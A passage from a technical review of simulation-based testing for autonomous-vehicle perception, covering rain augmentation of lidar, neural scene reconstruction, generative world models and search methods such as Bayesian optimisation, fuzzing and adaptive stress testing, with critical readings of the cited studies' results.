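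The injected errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.1. Deleting a vehicle multiplied them by 5.2, and adding one by 2.2. A delay of 0.29 s made no significant difference, but a delay of 0.58 s tripled the odds. Turning the perceived scene 25° to the right multiplied them by 7.2, while turning it to the left had no significant effect. Nascimento and colleagues attribute the difference between left and right to the layout of this one junction, so the ranking of errors may not hold elsewhere.

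Persistent errors had a larger effect here too. In some runs, the program determined once, at the start, whether to apply an error for the whole run. In others, it determined this again in every cycle of about 15 milliseconds. The odds rose 3.9-fold in the first group and 2.3-fold in the second, even though only about 18% of the runs in the first group contained an error.

The paper's other main result is doubtful. It reports that the closest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 m without injection and 1.73 m less in the runs with a single decision at the start. If only 18% of those runs contained an error, the distance in the runs with errors would have had to shrink by about 9.5 m on average, which is more than the original 8.62 m. Some other difference between the two sets of runs must have contributed.

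Because the team chose the errors and their probabilities, the results show which errors the planner can tolerate, but not how often perception fails. They are still useful before a search. For example, if the planner tolerates a delay but not a missing vehicle, engineers can focus the computationally demanding physical simulation on conditions that cause perception to miss vehicles.

### Adding rain to a recording

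Testing the perception software itself requires raw sensor data. Engineers can take a recording from a dry day and compute how rain would have changed it. The street, the cars and their reflectances are then real, and the human labels remain valid. *DenoiseCP-Net* used this approach for cars that share lidar data, because no real recordings of such cars in bad weather existed.

Kilic and colleagues' method, LISA (Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation), processes each lidar point separately. Suppose a point lies 77.1 m away on the pedestrian's dry coat, which reflects 30% of the light, and the engineer sets the rain rate to 16 mm/h.

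1. LISA calculates the weakest detectable echo as 0.9/R_max², where R_max is the lidar's maximum range from its data sheet. For the example lidar R_max is 173 m, which gives 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ in arbitrary units.
2. It calculates the coat's echo in rain as ρe^(−2αR)/R². With α = 0.00197 per metre, this is 0.3 × 0.738/77.1², or 3.7 × 10⁻⁵.
3. It places raindrops at random in the beam and calculates the echo of each. In the paper's experiments, it placed every drop wider than 0.05 mm, which comes to about 3,400 drops here. On average only 0.06 of them lie within 2 m of the sensor, where a drop could outshine the coat.
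4. It compares the echoes. The coat's echo is above the threshold and almost always stronger than any drop's, so LISA keeps the point, lowers its reflectance to 0.22 and shifts its distance by a random error of a few centimetres.

LISA also labels each point as lost, scattered (moved to a raindrop) or original, so engineers know what the rain changed. The paper's formula for the drops' positions has a sign error. It multiplies the target's distance by r^(−1/3), where r is a random number between 0 and 1, which would put every drop behind the target. Anyone programming the method from the paper would need to use r^(+1/3) instead.

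LISA takes the coat's reflectance from the dry recording, so it doesn't account for the coat getting wet. At this rain rate, wetting would reduce the coat's echo to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the threshold, so the example lidar would lose the point that LISA keeps.

Working from a recording limits LISA in two other ways. It can't add a false raindrop echo where a pulse went into clear sky, because that pulse left no point to alter. The test is also open-loop, because the car follows its recorded path whatever the perception software reports.

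### How convincing the added rain is

Kilic and colleagues tested three object detectors on recordings from Waymo, a robotaxi company. One of them, PV-RCNN, scored a mean average precision of 63.9% in dry weather, 35.4% in rain simulated with LISA and 42.2% in real rain. The real and simulated rain fell on different scenes and probably at different rates, so the gap between the two rain scores is weak evidence about LISA's accuracy.

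How much a detector improves after training on the simulated rain is no better a test of the simulation's accuracy. Such training raised the score of SECOND, another detector, from 40.0% to 45.7% in real rain. But Kilic and colleagues conclude that the rain model of Goodin and colleagues greatly exaggerates rain, and PV-RCNN still improved more after training with that model than with LISA, so exaggerated rain can be good training data.

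A proper comparison needs the same objects in the same positions, both dry and in rain, and Kilic and colleagues knew of no public data set that offered this. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) describes recordings that partly meet this need. Mobile sprinklers produced rain on an outdoor test track while instruments measured its intensity and drop sizes, and two types of lidar recorded the scene.

Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that adding snow with LISA's method did not weaken the echoes from the remaining points the way real snow does. They kept the method's lost and scattered points but trained a neural network to supply the strength of each echo. For each kind of weather, they used 5,000 simulated and 5,000 real frames, without matching pairs. One network made simulated frames look real, and a second was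 trained to distinguish the results from real frames. A penalty discouraged echo strengths that departed from a physical formula.

That formula assumes a fixed precipitation rate of 30 mm/h, so a search program cannot vary the rain rate in the learned part. Anand and colleagues report that detectors trained on the result did about as well as detectors trained on real data, but as evidence of accuracy, this finding has the same weakness.

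### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Neural reconstruction turns a recording into a scene that engineers can view from new positions. A neural radiance field, a method from 2020, is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour c and a density σ. To compute a pixel, the program samples points along its line of sight and adds up their colours:

pixel colour = Σ Tᵢ (1 − e^(−σᵢδᵢ)) cᵢ

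Here δᵢ is the spacing between samples, and Tᵢ is the share of light that passes all the nearer points. Training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match the recorded ones. Gaussian splatting, introduced in 2023, replaces the network with many soft, partly transparent blobs, each with its own position, shape, opacity and colour. The program projects them onto the image and blends them from front to back, which is much faster. Haghighi and colleagues list reconstruction methods for lidar as well as cameras.

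Engineers reconstruct each moving object separately from the background so that they can delete a car, move it or insert one from another recording. The edited scene has gaps wherever the recording didn't capture a surface, such as the road beneath a parked car. Lighting is harder to edit because the basic methods store the colours that reached the camera and don't separate the materials from the illumination. A deleted car can therefore leave its shadow behind. Engineers also can't lower the sun by one degree, so the basic methods are unsuitable for a search over glare.

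Reconstructed images get worse as the simulated camera moves away from the recorded path. A car driving straight down a street sees each surface from a narrow range of angles, so a wall reconstructed at the wrong distance can still produce the right pixels. Suppose the reconstruction places a wall at 21 m when it is actually at 20 m. If the simulated camera moves half a metre to the side, the wall appears 0.07° out of place, or about 2 pixels for pixels 0.03° wide. If it moves a full lane width of 3.5 m, the error grows to about 15 pixels. Surfaces that the recording never showed appear as blurs or holes.

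Reconstruction therefore suits closed-loop tests of braking better than tests of swerving. A car that brakes for a pedestrian stays in its lane and passes through the recorded positions at different times. If a search program can also vary the car's sideways position, it will tend to find the positions where the reconstructed image is worst, and many of the failures it reports will be false alarms.

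### Sensor data from generative world models

A generative world model is a neural network that continues a scene based on what has happened so far and the controls it receives. It doesn't need a recording of the street it simulates. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), from NVIDIA, adapts such models for interactive simulation. The controls can include text, actions, a source video, and maps of depth, outlines or object types. The driving version generates several camera views and lidar data together.

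The model can predict the consequences of actions by itself, or an ordinary simulator can track the scene while the model generates the sensor data. The second arrangement is much more useful for a search because the simulator has the true position of every object. But those positions match the generated images only if the model draws what the simulator specifies. If the model leaves out a distant pedestrian, the perception software will correctly report an empty road but receive a negative robustness value, and a search for missed pedestrians would collect such false alarms.

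In closed-loop tests, the simulated car also reacts later than the real one would, because the model generates images in groups of at least four and the driving software must supply its actions for the whole group before it receives any of the images. At 30 images a second, four images take 0.13 s, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 3.3 m. The model's memory is also limited, so it may discard older parts of the drive, and an object that leaves the view could look different when it returns.

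The training rewards output that resembles recordings, so a plausible image may not obey sensor physics. For example, a generated image of glare can have convincing haze but too little noise, and the perception software may then detect a car that it would miss in a real camera image. Text is also too vague to set a weather parameter precisely. In the pedestrian example, the lidar meets its requirement at 11 mm/h of rain and violates it at 13 mm/h, although both are "heavy rain". NVIDIA states that showing whether the simulator meets users' needs "still requires independent validation".

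Some learned models have physical controls. *Controllable Radar Simulation with Waveform Parameter Embedding* (2025) points out that a purely generative radar model can't extrapolate to a radar with other settings. The paper's model takes a map of reflecting points and four numbers that describe how the radar blurs a single point in distance, speed and direction. Engineers can change these numbers to imitate another radar. Simulating one frame took 0.04 s, against 0.61 s for a physics-based method. However, the model represents multipath echoes as randomly placed points and doesn't link a ghost pedestrian to the crash barrier that causes it, so a search that moved the barrier couldn't show how this affects ghosts.

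### Choosing between them

Engineers can combine these methods. For example, they can insert a pedestrian into a reconstructed street and then add rain with a physical model, as long as they also make the pedestrian's coat look wet.

| Method | Cost | What engineers can control | Ground truth | Validity outside the recorded conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical simulation | High, especially for cameras and exact radar | Every parameter in the models | Exact | Good where the physics and material values are right |
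| Perception error model | Very low once fitted | Object positions and the errors themselves | Exact, but for testing the planner only | Poor, because it has no cause for a new error |
| Recording altered by a weather model | Low, apart from running the perception software | Weather, but not the car's path | Human labels, plus a record of each change | Good for the modelled effects, none for omitted ones such as wet cloth |
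| Neural reconstruction | A separate fit for each scene, then fast rendering | Objects and small changes of viewpoint, but hardly the light | Labels from the recording, exact positions for inserted objects | Falls with distance from the recorded path |
| Generative world model | Very high to train, with real-time use as the aim | Text, actions and scene layout, but few physical quantities | Exact only if the output follows the layout | Unknown until someone checks it against real sensors |

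## Searching for the most severe failures

The search program has to find the scene with the lowest robustness value. It does this by minimising f(x) over the permitted ranges, where x contains one value for each parameter and f(x) is the resulting robustness value. Because f has no formula, the program can evaluate it only by running a simulation. Each run takes seconds or minutes, and repeating it may give a slightly different result. The program may also be limited to a few hundred runs.

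The lowest score is not always the most useful result. In the pedestrian example, it occurs at the edge of the search ranges, with 20 mm/h of rain and a coat that reflects 5% of the light. The lidar first detects this pedestrian at about 30 m, the robustness value is −47.5 m, and the car hits the pedestrian at 24 m/s. But the car also fails with the same coat on a dry day, so engineers learn little about rain from this result. They also need to find milder failures and failures with other causes.

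### Random sampling as the baseline

The simplest search draws scenes at random. If a share p of scenes fails, the chance that N runs include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A 95% chance requires about 300 runs when p = 1% and about 3,000 runs when p = 0.1%, which would take 25 hours at 30 seconds per run.

Quasi-random methods spread the scenes more evenly than random draws, which leave gaps and clusters. Latin hypercube sampling, for example, divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once. With ten runs and rain rates from 0 to 20 mm/h, exactly one run has a rate between 0 and 2 mm/h.

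Random sampling is easy to run on many computers at once, doesn't depend on a well-designed score, and gives an estimate of how common failures are. It is also hard to beat when failures are common. About 44% of scenes violate the 77.1 m requirement when the rain and coat distributions come from the Scenic program and the van is left out. Random sampling then needs two or three runs on average to find a failure, so more sophisticated methods need to be tested on rarer failures.

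### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation puts more computation into choosing each scene so that it needs fewer simulations. It fits a surrogate, here a statistical model that predicts the scores of scenes it has not yet simulated and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then runs the scene that looks most promising and refits the surrogate with the result included.

Suppose the program varies only the rain rate and has run two scenes with the 30% coat. The robustness value was +12.1 m at 4 mm/h and −0.2 m at 12 mm/h. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar scenes have similar scores. Here, the engineers assume that scores vary by about 10 m around the average of the two results, and that two scenes whose rain rates differ by d have a correlation of k(d) = e^(−d²/128). The prediction for a rain rate r is then

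5.95 + 15.6 × [k(r − 4) − k(r − 12)]

The uncertainty is small near the two completed runs and grows with distance from them. The program searches for low values, so it can rank each candidate by its predicted value minus twice the uncertainty.

| Rain rate | Predicted robustness | Uncertainty | Prediction minus twice the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm/h | +14.7 m | 3.9 m | +6.9 m |
| 8 mm/h | +6.0 m | 1.7 m | +2.5 m |
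| 16 mm/h | −2.8 m | 3.9 m | −10.5 m |
| 20 mm/h | −1.4 m | 7.4 m | −16.2 m |

The program runs the scene at 20 mm/h and gets −10.5 m. If it had used the prediction alone, it would have chosen 16 mm/h, where the true value is −5.6 m. Giving extra weight to scenes with uncertain predictions keeps the search from settling too early near the first failure it finds.

This method is most useful with a handful of parameters and simulations that take minutes. It is unnecessary for one parameter, because ten evenly spaced runs would be enough. With dozens of parameters, most scenes are far from every completed run, so the surrogate can predict little about them. The method also assumes that the score changes smoothly, but a neural network may detect a pedestrian in a grey coat and miss one in a slightly darker coat.

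### Changing one scene step by step

Simulated annealing needs no surrogate. It changes one scene slightly and keeps the new version if the score falls. If the score rises by Δ, it keeps the new version with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. For example, it keeps a scene that scores 2 m higher 61% of the time at T = 4 m but only 2% of the time at T = 0.5 m. The search can therefore leave a shallow minimum early on, but later it tends to stay near the minimum it has reached.

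In 2019, Tuncali and colleagues used annealing in Sim-ATAV, a test program built on the Webots simulator. They tested a simple driving program that used a camera network called SqueezeDet. In the main scenario, a pedestrian walks out from between parked cars. Sim-ATAV varied the speeds, the car's position in its lane, the model of a parked car, and the colours of that parked car and the pedestrian's clothes. It first ran 195 scenes that covered combinations of these values. For each requirement, it then took the scenes that had passed by the smallest margin and used up to 300 more runs to try to make them fail.

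The 195 covering scenes produced 67 violations of the requirement not to collide, and annealing added 5. For the requirement to detect visible objects in time, the scenes produced 65 violations and annealing added 8. About one in three covering scenes thus violated each requirement, while annealing found a new violation once in 38 to 60 runs. These rates don't show whether annealing was better or worse, because it started from scenes where the first method had found no failures, and Tuncali and colleagues report no random search from the same starting points.

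In a second scenario, a badly chosen score misleads the search. The car turns left at a junction while another car runs a red light at up to 35 m/s. Minimising the distance between the two cars soon produces collisions that no driver could have avoided. Tuncali and colleagues therefore searched only for collisions that came shortly after a perception failure, and annealing found one after 58 runs.

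### Evolving a population of scenes

Evolutionary search runs a first generation of many scenes, selects those with the best scores as parents, combines the parameter values of two parents, changes some values at random and runs the results as the next generation. The runs within a generation are independent, so engineers can spread them over many computers. The method also works with parameters that have no natural order, such as the model of a car. But it usually needs more runs than Bayesian optimisation when there are few parameters. In the survey by Zhong and colleagues, seven of the 22 methods from 2016 to 2020 were evolutionary, three used Bayesian optimisation and three used annealing.

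With a population, a search can also pursue several objectives without adding them up. Suppose engineers want a large violation in as little rain as possible. With the 30% coat, the robustness value is −1.6 m at 13 mm/h, −5.6 m at 16 mm/h and −10.5 m at 20 mm/h. None of these scenes is better than another on both objectives, so a multi-objective search keeps all three. It would drop a scene with 16 mm/h and −1 m, because the first scene has both less rain and a larger violation. The remaining scenes form the Pareto front. NSGA-II, the most widely used algorithm of this kind, ranks scenes by how close they are to the front and, when scenes rank equally, prefers those with few neighbours.

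Raja Ben Abdessalem and colleagues adapted NSGA-II to vision-based driver assistance between 2016 and 2018. Zhong and colleagues list three of the resulting programs, all run in the PreScan simulator. The first tested a collision warning system, another tested automatic braking, and the third looked for failures that arise when two assistance functions are combined. All three varied weather or light, which was unusual at the time. The first program, NSGA2-SM, trained neural networks to predict the scores so that it could skip simulating unpromising scenes. NSGA2-DT trained a decision tree, which splits the parameter space with rules such as "speed above 15 m/s and pedestrian closer than 30 m", and concentrated the search on the regions with the most failures. Engineers can also read the tree's rules to see where the system fails.

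### Fuzzing a complete driving system

Fuzzing comes from software security. A fuzzer takes a valid input and changes it at random. If the new version affects the program in a new way, the fuzzer keeps it to change further. A fuzzer can start from a few example scenes and add or remove objects, whereas Bayesian optimisation usually needs a fixed list of parameters.

*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) applied this to Apollo 7.0, a version from December 2021, in the LGSVL simulator. The fuzzer, SimsV, started from ten scenes with one object each. It could add, remove, swap, move or rotate objects and change their speeds, but it did not change the weather. It ran for 1,200 five-second rounds. In 900 of these, SimsV kept a scene if it activated neurons in Apollo's detection networks that the previous version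 of the scene had not. In the other 300, it kept scenes in which Apollo missed more objects.

Neuron activation was a poor guide for the search. Over 300 rounds, the share of activated neurons in the lidar network rose only from 81% to 83%. The two criteria also led to different scenes, with most objects to the left of the car under the first and all around it under the second, so activating new neurons was not the same as finding more missed objects.

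Pham and colleagues then let selected scenes run for up to 45 seconds. They found 11 with serious consequences, although the separate counts of eight collisions, one needless stop and four wrong lanes add up to 13. They extended only the scenes that already looked dangerous, so 11 in 1,200 is not a failure rate. They also ran no unguided fuzzer for comparison, so random changes might have done as well. The individual cases are more informative. In one collision, Apollo had detected the pedestrian in only 45% of frames over the previous four seconds, and detection became reliable half a second before impact, too late to prevent it.

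The largest reported advantage of a search comes from the 2024 weather study by Li and colleagues, whose program found about four times as many corner cases as its competitor in 100 simulations. They tested Apollo 8.0 in CARLA, after adding a model of lidar in fog to the simulator. Their program used simulated annealing with a score that combined perception errors and the smallest distance to another road user. The text of the paper reverses the sign in the acceptance rule, so a program written from it would accept every worse scene. Li and colleagues ran three rounds of 100 simulations and checked every corner case by hand.

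The competitor, DriveFuzz, ran in the same fog but used fixed vehicle models, while the annealing program could swap a car for a fire engine or a motorcycle. Li and colleagues had also given their program five factors that earlier experiments had shown to cause accidents in fog, including small objects, tall vehicles and slopes. The fourfold difference therefore mainly reflects this advance knowledge and the larger choice of vehicles. A comparison of the search methods alone would have had to give DriveFuzz both. Li and colleagues also ran their own program with a random score and found fewer corner cases, which is better evidence that the score helped.

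All the scenes had a visibility of 30 m. The Japanese framework's example road closes when visibility drops below 50 m, so on such a road all these failures would fall outside the operational design domain.

### Screening in a cheap simulator

Most scenes in a search are harmless, so multi-fidelity search screens scenes in a fast, simplified simulator and runs only those that look dangerous in a slower, detailed one. However, a scene that passes in the simplified simulator may fail in the detailed one. In the pedestrian example, a lidar model that left out the wetting of the coat would screen out every rain failure of the 30% coat.

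In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when a fast simulator is good enough to use in place of a slow one. They ran 592 scenes in both and trained a classifier to predict from a scene's parameters whether the two would agree on pass or fail. During the search, which used NSGA-II, they ran a scene in the fast simulator only if the classifier gave agreement a probability above 0.8.

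They tested two systems. Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, ran either in CARLA with simulated lidar or in a simple program that supplied the true positions of all objects. FrenetiX, a planning program, ran either in BeamNG.tech, which models vehicles in detail, or in CommonRoad, a two-dimensional simulator. The baselines used each simulator alone or a surrogate that predicted the scores. All methods had the same search time. The table gives the average number of failures over six searches, counting only failures that also occurred in the more detailed simulator.

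| Scenario | Search time | Cheap simulator only | Expensive simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crossing | 3 hours | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Autoware Mini, car cutting in | 2.5 hours | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| FrenetiX, lane change | 6 hours | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

SimFusion found the most failures in every scenario. Most of the gain seems to have come from mixing in runs on the simulator that needs less compute, with a smaller share from the classifier. Sorokin and colleagues instead credit the classifier rather than the use of two simulators. But in their control experiment, SimFusion's advantage over choosing the simulator at random for each scene was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. For FrenetiX, random switching must therefore have found about 36 failures, more than twice as many as the more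 compute-intensive simulator alone.

Collecting the classifier's training data for the pedestrian scenario took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as one search. Spread over six searches, this raises the time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, which is still less than the surrogate's 99 seconds. An engineer who runs only one search would spend about 152 seconds per failure, against 142 with the slow simulator alone, so the method saves time only from the second search onwards. These times also leave out the final check of the failures in the slow simulator, and this omission favours any method that finds some of them in the fast one.

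The screening also missed failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of the scenes that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the slow one, where 20% of the pedestrian scenes and 16% of the lane-change scenes failed. Autoware Mini's fast simulator can't produce perception failures, because it gives the planner the true objects. The classifier has to predict such failures from three numbers: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts walking. If rain, clothing and light were added, it would need far more training scenes.

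It is also unclear whether the faster simulators more often miss failures or report false ones. Sorokin and colleagues write that missed failures are more common, but the precision and recall in the same paper imply the opposite for both systems. Engineers who adopt the method should measure both kinds of error on their own simulators, and keep using the slower simulator to check a random share of the scenes that passed in the faster one.

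### Flat scores

A pass-or-fail score doesn't guide the search toward more severe failures, and even the first-detection distance can be the same for many scenes. For example, the lidar may never detect the pedestrian in very heavy rain, so every such scene gets the same lowest value. Li and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested Autoware, another open-source driving system, on their fog scenes. It consistently mistook fog for obstacles when visibility was below 100 m, so they gave up testing it.

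Engineers can often restore a slope by using a quantity from earlier in the processing. For the 30% coat at 77.1 m in 16 mm/h of rain, the echo is 0.8 decibels below the lidar's threshold. This margin changes with every small change in the rain or the coat, even where the detection list contains no pedestrian. It doesn't capture errors in the neural network, so engineers should use it to guide the search but still use the original specification to decide what counts as a failure.

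Adding several quantities into one score brings back the problem of scale. Li and colleagues' score includes the inverse of the smallest distance to another road user. This term grows by only 0.05 when the distance falls from 20 m to 10 m, but by 0.5 when it falls from 2 m to 1 m. The search therefore follows the perception errors until a collision is close, and then follows the distance. The point at which it switches depends on two constants that the engineers choose.

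### Runs that don't repeat

The same scene can get a different score on each run. Some of this variation is intentional, such as random sensor noise and raindrop positions. The rest comes from how the programs run, for example when two of them exchange messages in a different order.

Timing is a common cause. Detailed rendering often makes a simulator run slower than real time, while the driving software may read the computer's ordinary clock. If one simulated second takes two real seconds, a tracker that uses the wrong clock will estimate that a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s is moving at 0.75 m/s. Li and colleagues solved this by intercepting Apollo's requests for the time and returning the simulator's time. Pham and colleagues slowed simulated time to a fifth of normal speed, because recording neuron activity slowed Apollo so much that it would otherwise have missed objects simply because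 it dropped sensor frames.

Searching for the lowest score worsens the effect of random variation, since it favours scenes whose scores were lowered by chance. Suppose 100 scenes all have a true robustness value of +3 m, and each run adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 m. The lowest of the 100 results will be about 3 − 2.5 × 2 = −2 m on average, so the program reports a failure although every scene meets the requirement.

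The remedy is to rerun the worst scenes with new random numbers and judge them only by the new results. Averaging nine reruns reduces the error from 2 m to about 0.7 m. Fixing the random numbers makes a failure reproducible, which helps with debugging, but a single fixed sequence can't show how often the scene fails. A surrogate can also allow for noise, so that the search doesn't concentrate on a scene because of one unlucky run.

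The search is random too. Sorokin and colleagues ran each method six times, and the runs that used only the compute-intensive simulator found between 32 and 150 failures in the pedestrian scenario. Comparing two methods after one search each could have given a very different result.

### Many copies of one failure

A search program that has found one failure tends to keep finding similar ones, because scenes with slightly different speeds or colours also fail. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of how many different problems the system has. In the pedestrian scenario, the surrogate search of Sorokin and colleagues found more than twice as many failures as the slower simulator alone. But when they sorted the failures from all methods into groups, the surrogate's failures covered only 11% of the groups, compared with 60% for the slower simulator and 94% for SimFusion.

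Some methods look for varied failures from the start. The program can penalize scenes similar to failures it has already found, or divide the parameter space into cells and keep only the worst scene in each. In the pedestrian example, cells that combine bands of rain rate with bands of coat reflectance would produce a map showing that failures begin below a reflectance of 18% on a dry day and below 42% in 20 mm/h of rain. This is more useful to an engineer than many variations on a black coat in heavy rain. The drawback is that the program uses some of its runs on cells where nothing fails.

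The number of distinct corner cases a search finds depends on how it defines distinct scenes. Li and colleagues treat two scenes as distinct if the car starts or finishes in a different place. This rule is simple to check, but it can count a single fault, such as failing to detect fire engines in fog, as a new corner case at every junction on the map. It also counts two unrelated faults on the same route as one.

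### Grouping failures and finding the cause

Engineers group failures automatically by describing each one with a list of numbers and using a clustering program to find dense groups. Sorokin and colleagues used HDBSCAN, which doesn't require the number of groups in advance and leaves isolated cases unassigned. They described each encounter with numbers such as the smallest distance, the car's speed at that moment and its strongest braking. These numbers separate a late stop from a collision at full speed, but not a failure caused by a wet coat from one caused by a hidden pedestrian, since both may lead to the same late stop. For perception failures, the list should also include the number of lidar points on the pedestrian, the strength of the echoes, how much of the body was in view, and the first processing step at which the pedestrian was missing.

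Engineers need to study only one or two failures from each group closely. They first simplify the scene by removing objects and moving parameters towards ordinary values for as long as the failure persists. Then they change one condition at a time. In one of the fog failures that Li and colleagues describe, Apollo drove into a truck. The collision disappeared when they either removed the fog or replaced the truck with a lower car. The false echoes from the fog lay at about the height of the truck and merged with its points, so the failure needed both the fog and a tall vehicle. In a scene where Apollo hit a deer, Pham and colleagues replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, and the collision also disappeared.

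Such tests can seem to contradict each other when a failure needs a combination of conditions. With the 30% coat in 16 mm/h of rain, the robustness value is −5.6 m. It rises to +7.6 m if engineers keep the coat dry but leave the rain in the air, and to +5.4 m if they wet the coat but clear the air. Either result alone would suggest a single cause, but the failure needs both the wet coat and the rain in the air, which engineers find out only by testing all four cases. Tuncali and colleagues saw the same with colours. SqueezeDet missed one white car next to a pedestrian in white trousers, but detected a white car of another model in the same place.

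The cause of a failure may also lie outside perception. In another of the fog cases, Apollo misjudged which lane it was in and failed to turn right, a fault that Li and colleagues trace to planning and localisation. Engineers can check for this by rerunning the scene with the true object list, since better perception won't help if the car still fails.

In a 2020 study, researchers from Boeing and the University of California tested an experimental taxiing system, in which a neural network uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a runway. They described the scenes in Scenic, ran them in the X-Plane flight simulator and searched for failures with a toolkit called VerifAI. The aircraft strayed far from the line in some scenes and left the runway in others. The team sorted the failures into cases, ran further tests to confirm the cause of each, and used what they learned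 to retrain the network. Retraining eliminated several of the cases and improved the system's overall performance in the simulator.

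## Searching for likely failures and estimating their rate

The worst scene in the pedestrian example, with the 5% coat in 20 mm/h of rain, is very improbable. If rain rates while it rains follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 mm/h, each additional 2 mm/h makes a rate about 2.7 times less likely. Combined with the coat distribution from the Scenic program, this makes a 30% coat in 16 mm/h of rain about 30 times as likely as the worst scene. The car still hits that pedestrian at about 8 m/s, so engineers would do better to fix the more likely failure first.

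The problem is worse when the search also controls other road users, because an oncoming car can always cause a collision by swerving into the lane at the last moment (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018, *Adaptive Stress Testing*).

### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. At each time step, the search program chooses a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind or an error in a measured position. A probability model gives the likelihood p(x | s) of that disturbance when the simulation is in state s. Among runs that end in a failure, the program searches for the one with the highest product of these likelihoods.

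Lee and colleagues treat this as a decision process, in which a program repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. Here the actions are the disturbances, and the reward has three parts:

- During the run, each disturbance earns the logarithm of its likelihood, log p(x | s).
- A run that ends in a failure earns a fixed bonus, which can be zero.
- A run that ends without a failure incurs a penalty, usually the distance by which it missed one.

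Adding log-likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so among the runs that fail, the most probable one has the highest total. Suppose a lidar misses a pedestrian in one sweep out of ten, independently each time, and five consecutive misses within ten sweeps cause a failure. A failing run with exactly five misses has a total of 5 ln 0.1 + 5 ln 0.9 = −12.0. A run with ten misses has a total of −23.0, because it is about 59,000 times less likely.

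In this example, the penalty for not reaching a failure has to exceed about 11. A run without any misses earns −1.1 before the penalty, so with a penalty of only 5 its total is −6.1. That is better than the −12.0 for the failure, and the program learns to avoid failures. Basing the penalty on the miss distance also gives near misses a better score, which guides the program towards failures.

The program can learn from these rewards with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that computer Go made famous. It builds a tree in which each branch is one choice of disturbance, and repeats four steps:

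1. Starting at the root, it follows the branch with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward earned after taking that branch, n is the number of times the program has taken it, N is the number of visits to the branching point, and c is a constant.
2. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds that point.
3. From there, it draws disturbances at random until the run ends.
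4. It updates the averages along the path.

The square-root term is larger for branches that the program has seldom tried. If one branch averages −12 after 20 visits and another averages −14 after two, then with c = 5 their values are −10.0 and −7.8, so the program tries the less visited branch again. There are infinitely many possible disturbances, so the program adds new branches only slowly as visits accumulate; otherwise it would never return to an old one.

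The method doesn't require access to the internals of the system under test. The search program can choose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly, and it can return to an earlier state by replaying the same seeds. Lee and colleagues needed this approach to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, because the prototypes were compiled software with a hidden state. They searched for the most likely near-collisions between aircraft. They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor to find encounters in which only the new system failed, a comparison that is useful for testing any software update.

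### Simulated rain on recorded drives

In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki, Itkina and colleagues applied the method to perception. They took 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes and added rain to the lidar data with LISA. In the system under test, PointPillars detected objects, AB3DMOT tracked them, and CoverNet predicted where they would go. Tracking failed if a vehicle's position was wrong by more than 2 m or its track was lost. Prediction failed if the five most confident predictions all ended more than 15 m from the vehicle's true position. Delecki and colleagues ignored failures that also occurred without rain.

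The search could use up to 2,000 iterations per scene, as could random search. The table gives the share of scenes in which each method found a failure.

| Rain rates | Failures sought | Stress testing | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30 and 40 mm/h | Tracking or prediction | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| 5, 10 and 15 mm/h | Tracking or prediction | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| 5, 10 and 15 mm/h | Prediction only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

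Stress testing found failures in twice as many scenes as random search in heavy rain, but its advantage was much smaller in lighter rain. It took 90 minutes per scene, against 60 for random search, so the gap would have been somewhat narrower at equal computing time. The percentages count scenes in which at least one of thousands of tries failed, so they are not failure rates on the road. The likelihoods are not road failure rates either, because they describe the random effects of rain on the lidar points when it is already raining, and such rain is rare.

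An adversarial attack called Iterative Salience Occlusion found failures in 69.1% of the scenes. It uses the detector's internal values to identify the lidar points that the detector relies on most, then deletes them until the detector misclassifies a vehicle. The attack removed 8.1% of the points on that vehicle, while stress testing in heavy rain removed 0.04%. Over the whole scene, however, the simulated rain moved or removed 4.1% of all points and the attack only 0.11%. The attack succeeded more often because it concentrated its changes where they did the most damage and did not have to keep them probable.

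The 0.04% is puzzling because it amounts to less than half a point on a vehicle with 1,000 lidar points. Either most failures came from noise and false points rather than missing ones, or the paper wrote the fraction 0.04 as a percentage.

In a simpler experiment, Delecki and colleagues let each point on one turning car disappear with a probability of 10%, so each additional missing point makes a sequence nine times less likely. Stress testing removed 15 points in a single time step, and the detector's estimate of the car's heading then changed by almost 180°. The attack removed 112 points. Over the same sweeps, its sequence would be less likely than the one from stress testing by a factor of 9⁹⁷, or more than 10⁹².

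### Stress testing a commercial truck

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the method on a commercial truck planner, carried out with the truck developer Torc Robotics. In simulation, a car cut in ahead of the truck, and the search program added errors to the car's perceived position. The truck never collided in 2,000 random runs. After 1,000 training runs, stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 further runs.

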